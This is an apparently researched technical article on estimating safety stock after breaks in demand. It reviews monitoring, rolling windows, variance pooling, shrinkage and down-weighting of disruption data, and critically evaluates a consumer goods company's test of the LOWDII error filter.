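| Monitoring, 20-period transition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Rolling window of 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Exponential weights, constant of 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Monitoring did no harm when nothing changed, but it captured only a small part of the possible gain after a large shift, because much of the 40-period test had passed by the time the method detected the break and completed the transition. The rolling window does not depend on an alarm, and it began to adapt in the first period after the shift.

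The results were similar for 94 quarterly British economic series. From 2000 to 2008, monitoring reduced forecast errors by an average of 3%, and averaging over windows reduced them by an average of 10%. Averaging was riskier, raising the error by as much as 30% for one series, while monitoring never raised it by more than 4%. For 97 American series, in which tests found far fewer breaks, monitoring changed the average error by only about 1%. Averaging increased it by 3% from 1975 to 1986 but reduced it by 5% from 1998 to 2008.

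This is good evidence against leaving a forecast unchanged until a test confirms a break. It is less direct evidence about safety stock, because Eklund and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasts, not of variance estimates. But variance breaks take longer to detect than level shifts of similar importance, so waiting for an alarm is likely to be at least as harmful, and using the smoothed variance avoids that wait.

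### How well people detect changes

Many planners adjust forecasts by eye. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) reports an experiment on how well people separate lasting changes from noise. Students forecast a demand series and earned more for accurate forecasts. The task had six versions, which combined temporary noise with a standard deviation of 10 or 40 units and permanent random changes in the level of demand with a standard deviation of 0, 10 or 40 units.

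The best forecast moves by a fixed share of the latest error. If W is the variance of the permanent steps divided by that of the noise, the share is

2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

The students overreacted to forecast errors when demand had no permanent steps. Every error was then noise, so the best share of the error to adjust by was zero, but they moved their forecasts by 39% of it. With steps of 40 and noise of 10, they underreacted, moving their forecasts by only 70% of the error when the best share was 94%.

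*Replication Report* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) repeated these two versions with 274 students at two American universities. The shares were 37% and 29% for stable demand and 79% at both universities for unstable demand, so the pattern held.

An earlier study, *Detecting regime shifts* (2005), proposed that this happens because people respond mainly to the signal they see and too little to how changeable its source is. A planner would then find one bad week equally alarming whether the item's sales have been steady for years or change every quarter.

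Overreaction hurts accuracy more than underreaction, as Kremer and colleagues also found. In the stable version, always moving by 39% of the error would make the standard deviation of forecast errors about 11% larger than necessary. In the unstable version, moving by 70% instead of 94% would increase it by only about 3%. The experiment did not test whether people notice changes in variability, which are harder to see on a chart.

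### Between suspicion and confirmation

After an alarm, the planner should first rule out causes other than a change in demand, such as a stockout, a typing mistake or a promotion missing from the forecast. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues warn that a recent forecast error may come from a disturbance that will not recur, and that an older error may still represent the risk the item faces.

If the level seems to have shifted, some actions cannot wait. For expensive and fast-moving items, Gardner lists placing priority orders, speeding up orders already on the way and warning important customers when demand rises, and cancelling unneeded orders when it falls. The planner can also raise the forecast part of the way at once and the rest as new sales confirm the shift.

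The planner can respond to a possible change in variance well before the evidence is conclusive. Suppose the standard deviation is either 20 units or has doubled to 40, and the choice is between 41 and 82 units of safety stock. At the costs implied by a 98% target, holding 82 is cheaper once the probability of a break exceeds about 25%. In the simplified Bayesian case, the probability passes that level after the second large error. While the probability is low, an intermediate amount, such as the 47 units after one large error, is better than either 41 or 82.

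The planner should wait longer before acting on a suspected fall in variability than on a suspected rise, because underestimating variability does more harm than overestimating it. In both cases, the planner should keep the old data and set a date to review the decision. Seven weeks of new errors are enough for a useful F test of a suspected doubling of the standard deviation, provided the test leaves out the weeks that first raised the suspicion. Those weeks stood out because their errors were large, so including them would make a false alarm look like a real break.

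## Using data from before a break

After a planner confirms a break, sales from the weeks before it may still be a good guide to how much demand varies, even if they no longer reflect average demand well. If the variability has changed too, the planner may be able to use the older data after adjusting for sales volume. Even data from a disturbance that has ended shows how large such a disturbance can be.

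### When only the level moved

If average demand has shifted but its variability hasn't, the planner can subtract each segment's mean from the weeks in that segment and pool what is left. With two segments, the calculation is

pooled variance = ((n1 − 1) × s1² + (n2 − 1) × s2²) / (n1 + n2 − 2)

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of weeks and s1 and s2 are the sample standard deviations. The divisor is two less than the number of weeks because the planner has to estimate two means.

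The level-shift item, which went from 100 to 160 units a week, has a true standard deviation of 20 at both levels. The sample standard deviations would differ slightly by chance, say 20.6 over the 156 weeks before the shift and 18.9 over the 52 weeks after it. The pooled variance is (155 × 20.6² + 51 × 18.9²) / 206 = 408, and the standard deviation is 20.2. For a 98% service level and a one-week lead time, this gives 41 units of safety stock, compared with 67 from the overall variance.

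Pooling the old and new data halves the standard error of the estimate, from 10% with one year of new data alone to 5%. The gain is larger soon after the shift. With only 13 weeks of new data, pooling reduces the standard error from 20% to between 5% and 6%.

The planner still has to estimate the new level using only the weeks after the break. With 13 such weeks and a four-week lead time, the error in that estimate raises the standard deviation of the lead-time forecast error from 40 to about 46 units, so the planner needs more safety stock.

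The pooled standard deviation also depends on the break date. If the planner places the break four weeks too late, four weeks at the new level fall in the old segment and raise the pooled standard deviation from 20 to 21.6. Leaving out the few weeks around an uncertain date avoids this and loses little data. False breaks lower the estimate, because the search picks the dates that reduce the variation most. In a four-year history, a false break that only just passes the PELT penalty of 16 lowers the pooled standard deviation by up to 4%.

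Subtracting each segment's mean matters most when the variance is estimated from sales rather than from forecast errors, because a single level shift in a long history adds little to the errors of an adaptive forecast.

### When spread grows with volume

Variability often changes along with the level. If customers buy independently and in constant amounts, the variance grows in proportion to average sales, so the standard deviation grows with the square root. If weather or paydays affect all customers at once, the standard deviation may grow in proportion to sales. A power law covers both cases:

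standard deviation = a × mean^b

The exponent b is 0 if the spread is constant, 0.5 if customers buy independently, and 1 if the spread grows in proportion to mean demand. Ecologists call this relationship Taylor's law, after L. R. Taylor, who described it for animal populations in 1961.

To pool data under the power law, the planner divides each week's difference from its segment mean by that mean raised to the power b, then multiplies the standard deviation of the results by the current mean raised to the same power. With b = 1, this pools relative errors. The table shows the estimates for the level-shift item with three values of b, first from only the 156 old weeks and then from all 208.

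| Exponent | Standard deviation, old weeks only | Safety stock | Standard deviation, all weeks | Safety stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 41 | 20.0 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 52 | 24.1 | 49 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 66 | 29.5 | 60 |

For this item, only the first row is right. With b = 1, the planner would still hold 19 surplus units one year after the shift, because the old weeks outnumber the new ones and had larger relative errors.

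The planner can test the exponent by comparing the variances of the two segments. After a rise from 100 to 160, the new variance should be 1, 1.6 or 2.56 times the old one if the exponent is 0, 0.5 or 1, respectively. In the sample above, the ratio is (18.9 / 20.6)² = 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.32. The interval excludes 1.6 and 2.56, so a constant spread is the best of the three assumptions. If the same ratio came from 13 new weeks, the interval would run from about 0.37 to 1.93 and would exclude only 2.56.

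The exponent is hard to estimate from a small shift, but the choice of exponent then matters less. After a rise from 100 to 110 units, the estimated standard deviation would be between 20 and 22 for any exponent from 0 to 1. If many items have had level shifts, the planner can estimate b by plotting the change in each item's log standard deviation against the change in its log mean and taking the slope. Comparing large and small items on the same date is less reliable, because they may differ in more than volume.

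Fernández-Palacios and colleagues studied a consumer goods company that scaled every product's safety stock in proportion to its forecast. They used the Breusch–Pagan test to check whether squared errors rose or fell with the forecast, and found a relationship in 47.1% of the 153 SKUs. The true share may be lower, because the test assumes independent errors and they applied it to overlapping four-week totals.

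In place of proportional scaling, they estimated a line for each SKU:

expected squared error = ω + β × forecast

Neither constant can be negative. If β is zero, the spread is constant, and if ω is zero, it grows with the square root of the forecast. The method doesn't allow faster growth than this, so it would underestimate the spread for a product whose spread grows in proportion to the forecast.

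In a simulation of the company's stock, this scaling made no significant difference to average inventory or the share of units delivered. It helped more when the relationship was stronger. The effect on the share delivered differed by about 0.93 percentage points between SKUs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the test statistic. Scaling therefore seems worthwhile for products with clear evidence of a relationship, but not for every product.

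When the evidence is unclear, it is safer to assume that the spread grew after a rise in sales and stayed the same after a fall, because both assumptions protect against stockouts. If average demand fell from 160 to 100 while the standard deviation stayed at 20, scaling the standard deviation in proportion to the average would cut the safety stock to 26 units and the service level to about 90%.

### Borrowing from similar items

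After a variance break that volume does not explain, the planner may have only a few relevant weeks for the item itself. Similar items can supply the missing information. Shrinkage combines the item's own variance with the group's average variance:

shrunk variance = (g × group variance + d × item variance) / (g + d)

Here d is the item's number of new weeks minus one, and g sets how much weight the group gets. The more the items in the group truly differ, the smaller g should be. If c is the coefficient of variation of their true variances, the value that minimises the mean squared error, assuming normal errors, is

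g = 2 + 2/c²

Sample variances differ partly by chance, so the planner has to remove the chance variation before calculating c. If C is the coefficient of variation of the sample variances, and each variance is calculated from d + 1 weeks of data, then c² is (C² − 2/d) / (1 + 2/d). For items with a year of data and a C of 0.55, c is about 0.5 and g is about 10.

For example, suppose an item has nine weeks of sales since the break and a sample standard deviation of 14. Similar items with the same sales volume have an average variance of 484 (a standard deviation of 22). The shrunk variance is (10 × 484 + 8 × 196) / 18 = 356, so the shrunk standard deviation is 18.9. If the true standard deviation is 20, the item's own estimate would give a service level of about 92%, and the shrunk estimate about 97%. At that true value, nine weeks of data would produce an estimate of 14 or lower about 14%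 of the time.

On average across such a group, shrinkage reduces the mean squared error of the variance estimate by 56% compared with using each item's own nine weeks, and by 44% compared with using the group value for every item. The group value gets less weight as data arrive, and after a year the item's own variance has 84% of the weight.

Shrinkage biases the estimate for an item whose variance really is unusual. If an item in this group had a true standard deviation of 40, its shrunk estimate would typically be about 31 and its service level about 95%. The choice of group matters for the same reason. When a break affects a whole store, other items in that store are useful if their variances are also estimated from data after the break. The variances of items that sell in different volumes need scaling first.

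Researchers have also used information from similar series for the forecast itself. Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov extend the standard classification of exponential smoothing models to help forecasters learn from similar retail series with very short histories. *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information* (2020) combines the effects of past shocks on similar series and adds the result to the original forecast. Its example is the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips, but a retailer could do the same with sales at other stores where a competitor has opened.

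### Temporary disturbances

When a disturbance has ended, the planner can delete the affected weeks, give them less weight or model them. For example, the errors in a two-year history might normally have a standard deviation of 20, but one of 100 during an eight-week disruption. The overall standard deviation is then about 34, which gives 69 units of safety stock. Deleting the eight weeks lowers the standard deviation to 20 and the safety stock to 41 units. That suits an ordinary week, but it may be far too little if the disruption ended only last week.

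Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, developed a way to give less weight to data from unusually volatile months. A VAR, or vector autoregression, forecasts several series together from their past values. They used monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. Their problem resembles the planner's because their data include an extreme change. Unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about 100 times its typical monthly change.

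Their method multiplies the usual standard deviation of the errors by a factor s. The factor is 1 before March 2020 and takes a separate value in each of March, April and May. After May, the amount by which it exceeds 1 shrinks by a fixed percentage each month. Dividing each month's data by that month's factor puts all the errors on the same scale, so the analyst can then estimate the model as usual.

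The estimated factors were about 17, 70 and 20. The factor of 70 applied to April 2020, so each squared error from that month was divided by about 4,900. Ordinary volatility models would handle such a jump poorly, because their estimates of how much volatility can change are based on past data, in which it may never have more than tripled. Lenza and Primiceri could estimate the factors directly because they knew when the disturbance began.

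They compared this method with two simpler ones. Treating the three months as ordinary data produced explosive, unreasonable estimates of how the economy responds to a rise in unemployment. Dropping the months gave almost the same estimates as down-weighting them, but narrower forecast ranges, especially for consumption in the near future. They concluded that dropping the months is acceptable for estimating the model's parameters but vastly understates forecast uncertainty.

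The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. The data stopped in May 2020, so Lenza and Primiceri had to assume how fast uncertainty would fade, and they centred that assumption on 20% a month. They judged the narrow ranges implausible but could not check them against later outcomes. In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they concluded only that dropping the data "may underestimate uncertainty". Other researchers have continued to use the method, and *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) adapts it to quarterly data.

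Other papers came closer to recommending deletion. According to *Pandemic Priors*, Schorfheide and Song found that forecasts made after the extreme months were as good as those from before the pandemic, and suggested excluding March to June 2020. *Pandemic Priors* itself adds a separate effect for each extreme month and lets the analyst choose how much of the variation those effects absorb. In its empirical example, the best setting discarded most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

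For the item with the eight-week disruption, down-weighting gives the same everyday standard deviation as deletion if the planner estimates the size of the disturbance from those eight weeks alone, because they then add no information about normal variability. The two methods differ in the weeks that follow. Errors in the disruption were five times their normal size, so the factor is 5. If its excess over 1 fades by 20% a week, safety stock would be 172 units one week after the disruption, 108 after four weeks and 50 after 13. The planner should check the fading rate against new errors, because a rate that is too slow means holding a lot of unnecessary stock.

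Scaling the errors does not correct a forecast that has adjusted to a temporary change in demand. Suppose demand jumps from 100 to 300 units for four weeks and then returns to 100. Exponential smoothing with a fraction of 0.3 raises the forecast to about 252 by the end of the four weeks. The forecast is then too high by 152 units in the first normal week, 106 in the second and 74 in the third. A model with a separate temporary component could capture the extra demand in that component and leave the underlying level near 100.

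Arora, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting demand during and after supply chain disruptions*, add components for disruption periods to the statistical model behind exponential smoothing. They tested this "shock smoother" and traditional methods on simulated and real data, both overall and in the separate phases of a disruption. Traditional methods performed poorly on disrupted demand, while the shock smoother improved overall accuracy and performed better in the individual phases.

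Lenza and Primiceri's method is therefore better suited to a disturbance that makes demand erratic, and the shock smoother is better suited to one that temporarily moves the forecast. The results are not directly comparable, because Lenza and Primiceri studied the width of forecast ranges for national economic data, while Arora and colleagues report the accuracy of demand forecasts. A disruption that does both may need both remedies. Better forecasts would remove the large errors caused by a slow return to normal, and a scale factor would allow for the remaining extra randomness.

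If the planner can measure the cause of a break, a regression can remove its effect. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) discusses regressing each economic series on Covid indicators, such as hospitalisations and deaths, and analysing the residuals. A drawback is that this assumes the economy has no effect on the spread of the virus. A retailer could use the number of days a store was closed, which its own sales are less likely to influence. To forecast during the disruption, the retailer would still have to guess future closures.

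These treatments all assume that normal conditions return. Hartwig, in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, points out that if the way shocks spread through the economy has changed, analysts should keep the pandemic data and discount the older data. For a planner, that would mean treating the disruption as the start of a structural break.

### Rare shocks and returning regimes

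The main objection to using only recent data is that they may contain no rare shocks. If a shock occurs once every five years on average, about 82% of single years contain none. A longer history only partly solves this, since 45% of four-year histories also contain none.

A recent year can also be too turbulent. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues describe a successful promotion in 2025 that was missing from the forecast and caused unusually large errors for two SKUs. A planner who used only that year's data would hold extra stock for an event that may not recur, or that the business could include in the forecast next time.

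A mixture of regimes keeps information about rare shocks without letting them dominate the estimate. If p is the share of weeks with a shock, then

chance of a stockout = (1 − p) × chance in a normal week + p × chance in a shock week

The planner looks for the safety stock that makes this total 2%. The table uses assumed error standard deviations of 20 in normal weeks and 100 in the 2% of weeks with a shock.

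| Basis for safety stock | Units | Service level, normal weeks | Service level, shock weeks | Service level, all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weeks only | 41 | 98.0% | 66% | 97.3% |
| Mixture | 44 | 98.6% | 67% | 98.0% |
| Overall variance | 50 | 99.4% | 69% | 98.8% |
| Shock weeks only | 205 | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The mixture requires only three more units than normal weeks alone. The overall variance requires nine more because it squares the rare errors, while the chance of a stockout depends on how often errors exceed the safety stock. Neither method gives much protection during a shock. With 44 units, about 80% of missed sales would occur in the shock weeks, so a business that measures service by units delivered has more reason to plan for them.

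A mixture is also useful when an old regime returns. If an item's standard deviation is now 20 but was 40 for a year in the past, the planner can keep 40 as the standard deviation of a second regime. As in the simplified Bayesian case, the safety stock then rises as recent errors make that regime more likely. Without the old data, the planner would have to estimate the higher variance from new errors alone, which can take months.

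After a break, sales may return to a regime older than the one that just ended. In a forecasting regression that uses the segment weights of Anatolyev and Kitov, a segment from several years ago can get more weight than the one just before the latest break.

The frequency of shocks is the hardest number to obtain. If five years of records contain one shock, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. Records from other stores and products narrow this range only if they cover separate events, and a pandemic that hits 500 stores counts as one event.

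A stress scenario estimates how much damage a particular shock would do, so the planner does not need to know precisely how often such shocks occur. The planner can test today's safety stock against the forecast errors from an old episode. Suppose demand exceeded the forecast by 120, 90, 60 and 30 units in four successive weeks, when the item sold 100 units a week. With safety stock restored to 41 units each week, the item would miss 79, 49, 19 and 0 sales, or 147 in total. If the item now sells 160 units a week and the shock grows in proportion, it would miss 316 sales in total.

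The planner can then decide whether to prepare for the episode separately. With a 98% target and a one-week lead time, an extra unit of safety stock is worth holding only if customers need it more often than one week in 50. A four-week episode every five years affects one week in 65, so it does not justify permanent stock that only such an episode would use. That stock would be worth holding if a missed sale during the episode cost more than 64 times as much as a leftover unit, whereas the 98% target implies 49 times.

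Cheaper protection may be available, such as an agreement with a supplier for faster deliveries or a central reserve that several stores share. A shared reserve works well when local events affect one store at a time, but it can run out quickly when all the stores need it at once. Keeping this protection separate also makes forecasting problems easier to see. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues warn that large buffers can absorb errors the business could have corrected, which weakens the incentive to find their causes.

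## A consumer goods test of one year against four years of errors

Comparing a long history with a short one is harder for real products than for invented examples, where the true standard deviation is known in advance. In July 2026, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues published a direct test using data from the consumer goods company they study. They set safety stocks from the company's forecast errors, using either 2024 alone or all four years from 2021 to 2024, and simulated how those stocks would have met actual demand in 2025.

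### Differences between the years

The test covered 153 SKUs with weekly forecasts. Before pooling the four years, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues checked whether the errors were similar from year to year. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejected the hypothesis of identical distributions in 44% of comparisons. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks, showed similar error levels in only 25% of cases. Barely 15% of SKUs had similar errors for three or more years.

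The errors became smaller and less biased over time, though not in every year. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues attribute the improvement to the company learning to forecast better.

The test results are better evidence of changes in bias than of changes in variability. With 52 errors in each year, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would usually miss even a doubling of the standard deviation, so many of the rejections probably reflect a change in the average error. Correlation between weeks also produces false rejections. If the correlation is 0.35 between neighbouring weeks and declines geometrically, the test rejects roughly 20% of comparisons between years with the same error distribution, instead of 5%. For overlapping four-week totals, it would reject about half.

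A changing bias inflates the four-year variance in the same way as a level shift in sales. The planner could remove the added variance by subtracting each year's average error before pooling, but the test did not include this method.

### How LOWDII filters errors

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues propose to keep all four years but drop the errors that distort them. Their filter is called LOWDII, short for Leave-One-Out Wasserstein Distributional Influence Index. It has four steps for each SKU:

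1. Remove one error and measure how far the distribution of the errors moves. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other.
2. Repeat this for every error, which gives each one an influence.
3. Subtract the median influence and divide by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the influences from their median.
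4. Drop every error with a score above 8, and calculate the standard deviation from the rest.

They present LOWDII as different from a rule based on size, because it should keep large errors that recur and drop only isolated ones. The mathematics does not support this. When a single error leaves a sample of n, the Wasserstein distance reduces to

influence = average distance from that error to the others / n

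This average grows steadily as an error moves away from the median in either direction. If the errors are symmetric, LOWDII therefore drops the largest ones, just as a size limit would.

Suppose an item has 208 normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 units. The median of the average distances is 19.5 units and their median absolute deviation is 3.2, so an error of about 45 units scores 8. One error of 100 units scores about 25. If ten of the 208 errors were 100 units, each would still score about 20, and the filter would drop all ten. Errors that large would occur in almost 5% of weeks, which is too often to leave them out when the target is 98%, and the resulting safety stock would give a service level of about 93%.

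The cut-off of 8 also removes some ordinary errors. When errors are normally distributed, it lies at 2.24 standard deviations, so the filter drops about 2.5% of them and lowers the estimated standard deviation by 8%. A cut-off of 6 would lower it by 14% and one of 10 by 4%. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues chose 8 partly from the literature on outliers and partly from a chart of the scores in their own data. Testing the same cut-off at another company would show how well it generalizes.

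### The simulated year

Every method used the same formula: 2.05 times the standard deviation of forecast errors added up over the four-week lead time, the approach that Saoud and colleagues recommend. The methods differed only in how they treated the past errors:

- all four years without changes ("raw")
- the latest year only, which is the company's current practice
- exponential smoothing with a half-life of 52 weeks
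- exponential smoothing with a half-life of 208 weeks
- four years without outliers, by the interquartile rule, which drops errors more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half
- four years filtered by LOWDII

The simulation followed the company's planning routine. Each week it scheduled production beyond a four-week frozen period, using the company's minimum production lots and the forecasts available at that time. Customers waited for goods that were out of stock. Weekly capacity for each product group matched the group's actual sales, so that capacity shortages would not distort the comparison.

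The simulation ran through 2025 demand 52 times, carrying the stock forward from one run to the next. This reduced the influence of where each product was in its production cycle, but it did not add evidence about demand. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña use a similar simulation in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026), the October version of their work on the safety stock formula, and point out that the repeated years are not independent replications.

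### Stock and service

The main measure of service was the fill rate, the share of requested units that the company delivered, with a target of 98%. The table compares each method's average stock with LOWDII's and gives service figures calculated from the published differences.

| Error history | Stock above LOWDII | Fill rate | Weeks without a stockout | Average stockout, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
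| LOWDII, four years | – | 98.1% | 97.8% | 7.1 |
| Latest year | 0.2% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 6.5 |
| Interquartile rule, four years | 5.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 5.9 |
| Smoothing, 52-week half-life | 17.5% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 4.0 |
| Four raw years | 19.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 3.8 |
| Smoothing, 208-week half-life | 22.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 6.9 |

Using four years of raw errors required almost 19% more stock than using only the latest year's. The latest year's errors were enough to meet the fill-rate target, so this company did not need the extra stock in 2025.

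According to the abstract, LOWDII reduced average stock by 5.1% to 22.6% relative to the benchmark methods. That range omits the 0.2% gap between LOWDII and the latest-year method, the comparison that matters most to the company because it already uses the latest year. Paired tests across the 153 SKUs, corrected for multiple comparisons, found no significant difference between these two methods in stock, fill rate, stockout duration or weeks without a stockout.

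The percentages also slightly overstate LOWDII's advantage. The average gap per SKU shows that they are shares of LOWDII's stock, not the rival's. As shares of the rival's stock, the reductions range from 4.9% to 18.4%, again excluding the latest year.

Every alternative also had a higher fill rate than LOWDII. With four raw years, the company would have failed to deliver about 1.0% of units on time, compared with 1.9% under LOWDII, so the extra stock did improve service. A planner who wanted only 98.1% could have used the raw errors with a smaller service factor, but the test does not show how much stock that would have required. Trapero and colleagues handle this better by plotting stock against service at four targets, so readers can compare methods at the same level of service.

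Part of the gap between LOWDII and the interquartile rule may come from LOWDII's stricter limit. For normal errors, LOWDII drops those beyond 2.24 standard deviations, while the interquartile rule drops those beyond 2.70. The interquartile rule would therefore give about 5% more safety stock even if the errors had not changed in four years.

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues still prefer LOWDII to the latest year because they consider one year too short to be reliable. The 188-cycle calculation they rely on applies to counting stockouts, not to estimating a standard deviation. A stronger argument is that a one-year estimate from overlapping four-week totals has a standard error of about 17% for each SKU. Such errors largely cancel out across 153 products, so the total can be good even when estimates for individual items are poor. But if these errors had mattered much here, the latest year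 should have had a lower fill rate than LOWDII, and it did not.

### Why slow smoothing did badly

The 52-week half-life sounds like a way of favouring recent data, but it leaves almost half the weight on older years.

| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 208-week half-life | 19% | 22% | 27% | 32% |
| 52-week half-life | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% |
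| Latest year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The larger errors in earlier years would explain why this method needed more stock than the latest year alone. Unexpectedly, the 208-week half-life needed the most stock of all. Its weights lie between equal weights and those of the 52-week half-life, so its stock should also have been between theirs if errors had shrunk every year.

The starting value of the smoothed variance may be the reason. The weights in the table assume that it has no influence, but in the usual updating formula it still has half its weight after 208 weeks if the half-life is 208 weeks, and a sixteenth if the half-life is 52. Suppose the standard deviation was 40, 30, 25 and 20 units in successive years, and the smoothing started from the first year's variance. The estimated standard deviations at the end of 2024 would be 34.6 units for the 208-week half-life, 29.7 for equal weights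 and 25.9 for the 52-week half-life, which is the same order as in the simulation.

This would also explain why the slowest smoothing led to more stock than the raw errors but a lower fill rate. If a few early errors set the starting value for each SKU, some products would get far too much safety stock and others too little. Alternatively, errors may have been unusually large in 2023, or the smoothed average error may have lagged behind as the bias shrank, which would make later errors look larger. Rerunning the method with weights that ignore the starting value would help to distinguish between these explanations.

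The test provides little evidence about faster smoothing. The half-life of 52 weeks corresponds to a smoothing constant of about 0.013, near the slow end of the usual range. With a constant of 0.05, about 93% of the weight would fall on the latest year. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues conclude that LOWDII outperforms methods based only on how recent the errors are, but the latest-year window is one of those methods and did as well as LOWDII.

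### If errors had grown

The company's forecasts had been improving, which favours any method that reduces the influence of old or large errors. A rise in variability would be a harder test, and failing it would be more costly. The table shows how three of the methods would perform for an item with normally distributed weekly errors, a one-week lead time and a 98% target probability of avoiding a stockout. Any change in variability comes after the third of the four years, and the figures ignore sampling error.

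| Standard deviation of errors | Four raw years | LOWDII | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 | 20.0 (98%) | 18.4 (97%) | 20.0 (98%) |
| Falls from 40 to 20 | 36.1 (over 99.9%) | 31.3 (over 99.9%) | 20.0 (98%) |
| Rises from 20 to 40 | 26.5 (91%) | 21.3 (86%) | 40.0 (98%) |

Each cell gives the estimated standard deviation and, in brackets, the resulting service level. After the rise, LOWDII does worse than the raw errors because the new errors look extreme beside three years of smaller ones. It drops about ten of the latest 52, though these errors show how much stock the item now needs. After a fall, it still leads to far too much stock, since most of the old errors are not large enough to be dropped.

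LOWDII and the latest year are therefore unlikely to perform equally in general, although they did in 2025. The company could test this further with data it already has, by setting stocks from 2021 and 2022 data, simulating 2023, and then moving forward a year at a time. This would give three validation years instead of one, although the first would have only two years of history.

The choice of products also limits how widely the result applies. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues kept 153 of the 218 SKUs sold that year, which made up 96.1% of production volume. They excluded 21 new products with too few records, 23 with strongly optimistic forecasts, and 21 whose calculated safety stock exceeded a month of sales. This left established products with fairly predictable demand. New products have no four-year history, and a year of errors may be too short to include the extremes of erratic demand.

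### The October study

The October study compares ways of calculating safety stock rather than lengths of history, since both of its methods use the same four years of errors filtered by LOWDII. The company's method applies the square-root rule to weekly errors and scales the result with the forecast. The new method adds up the errors over the weeks an order has to cover, using the forecasts available when the company placed it. It then fits a distribution to those totals and finds the safety stock that should deliver 98% of units.

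The new method reduced average stock by 9.9% and peak stock by 19.5%. The overall fill rate rose from 96.7% to 97.4%, because high-volume products did better. When every SKU counted equally, the fill rate fell by 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The share of weeks without a stockout fell from 96.1% to 95.3%.

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues also report that LOWDII alone reduced stock by 7.0% relative to the company's baseline. This is much larger than the 0.2% in July, but the two figures come from different safety stock formulas. The 7.0% should also be separate from the 9.9%, since both methods in that comparison already used the filter.

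Neither method reached the 98% target, even though LOWDII had reached it in July on demand from the same year. Two fast-selling products whose forecasts had left out promotions accounted for about 35% of the shortage. Without those two, the new method's fill rate was 98.2%. Whether a method meets its target can thus depend on the safety stock formula and on two products out of 153, which is a good reason to validate on more than one year.

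### Comparable tests elsewhere

The closest comparison is Trapero and colleagues' test on a manufacturer's products. Every method used the same stretch of past errors but weighted them differently, so the test does not show whether a shorter stretch would have been better. Trapero and colleagues also fitted each smoothing constant to the product's past errors, whereas the July test used half-lives fixed in advance. In their test, methods that gave more weight to recent errors did well at a lead time of four weeks, the same lead time as in the July test.

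In a separate simulation, Trapero and colleagues varied the length of the history. With 50 periods of normal demand, 25 of them used to estimate the safety stock, the smoothed variance fell slightly short of its targets. The empirical percentile fell well short of a 99% target, because so few errors give little information about the extreme tail. With 100 periods, all the methods performed similarly. The variance of demand was constant here, so the simulation measures the harm from a short history but not the benefit.

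Other tests that judge methods by stock costs are less directly relevant. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (2023) used data from Rossmann drugstores, Wikipedia and restaurants to compare a policy based on a window of past demand, a policy that relies on a forecast, and a combination of the two. The combination's cost was consistently close to that of the better policy, but the study did not compare windows of different lengths. Huang and Wang's nurse staffing test did, but at its 70% target, which window is best depends mainly on how well each follows the average, and much less on the rare large errors that determine safety stock at 98%.
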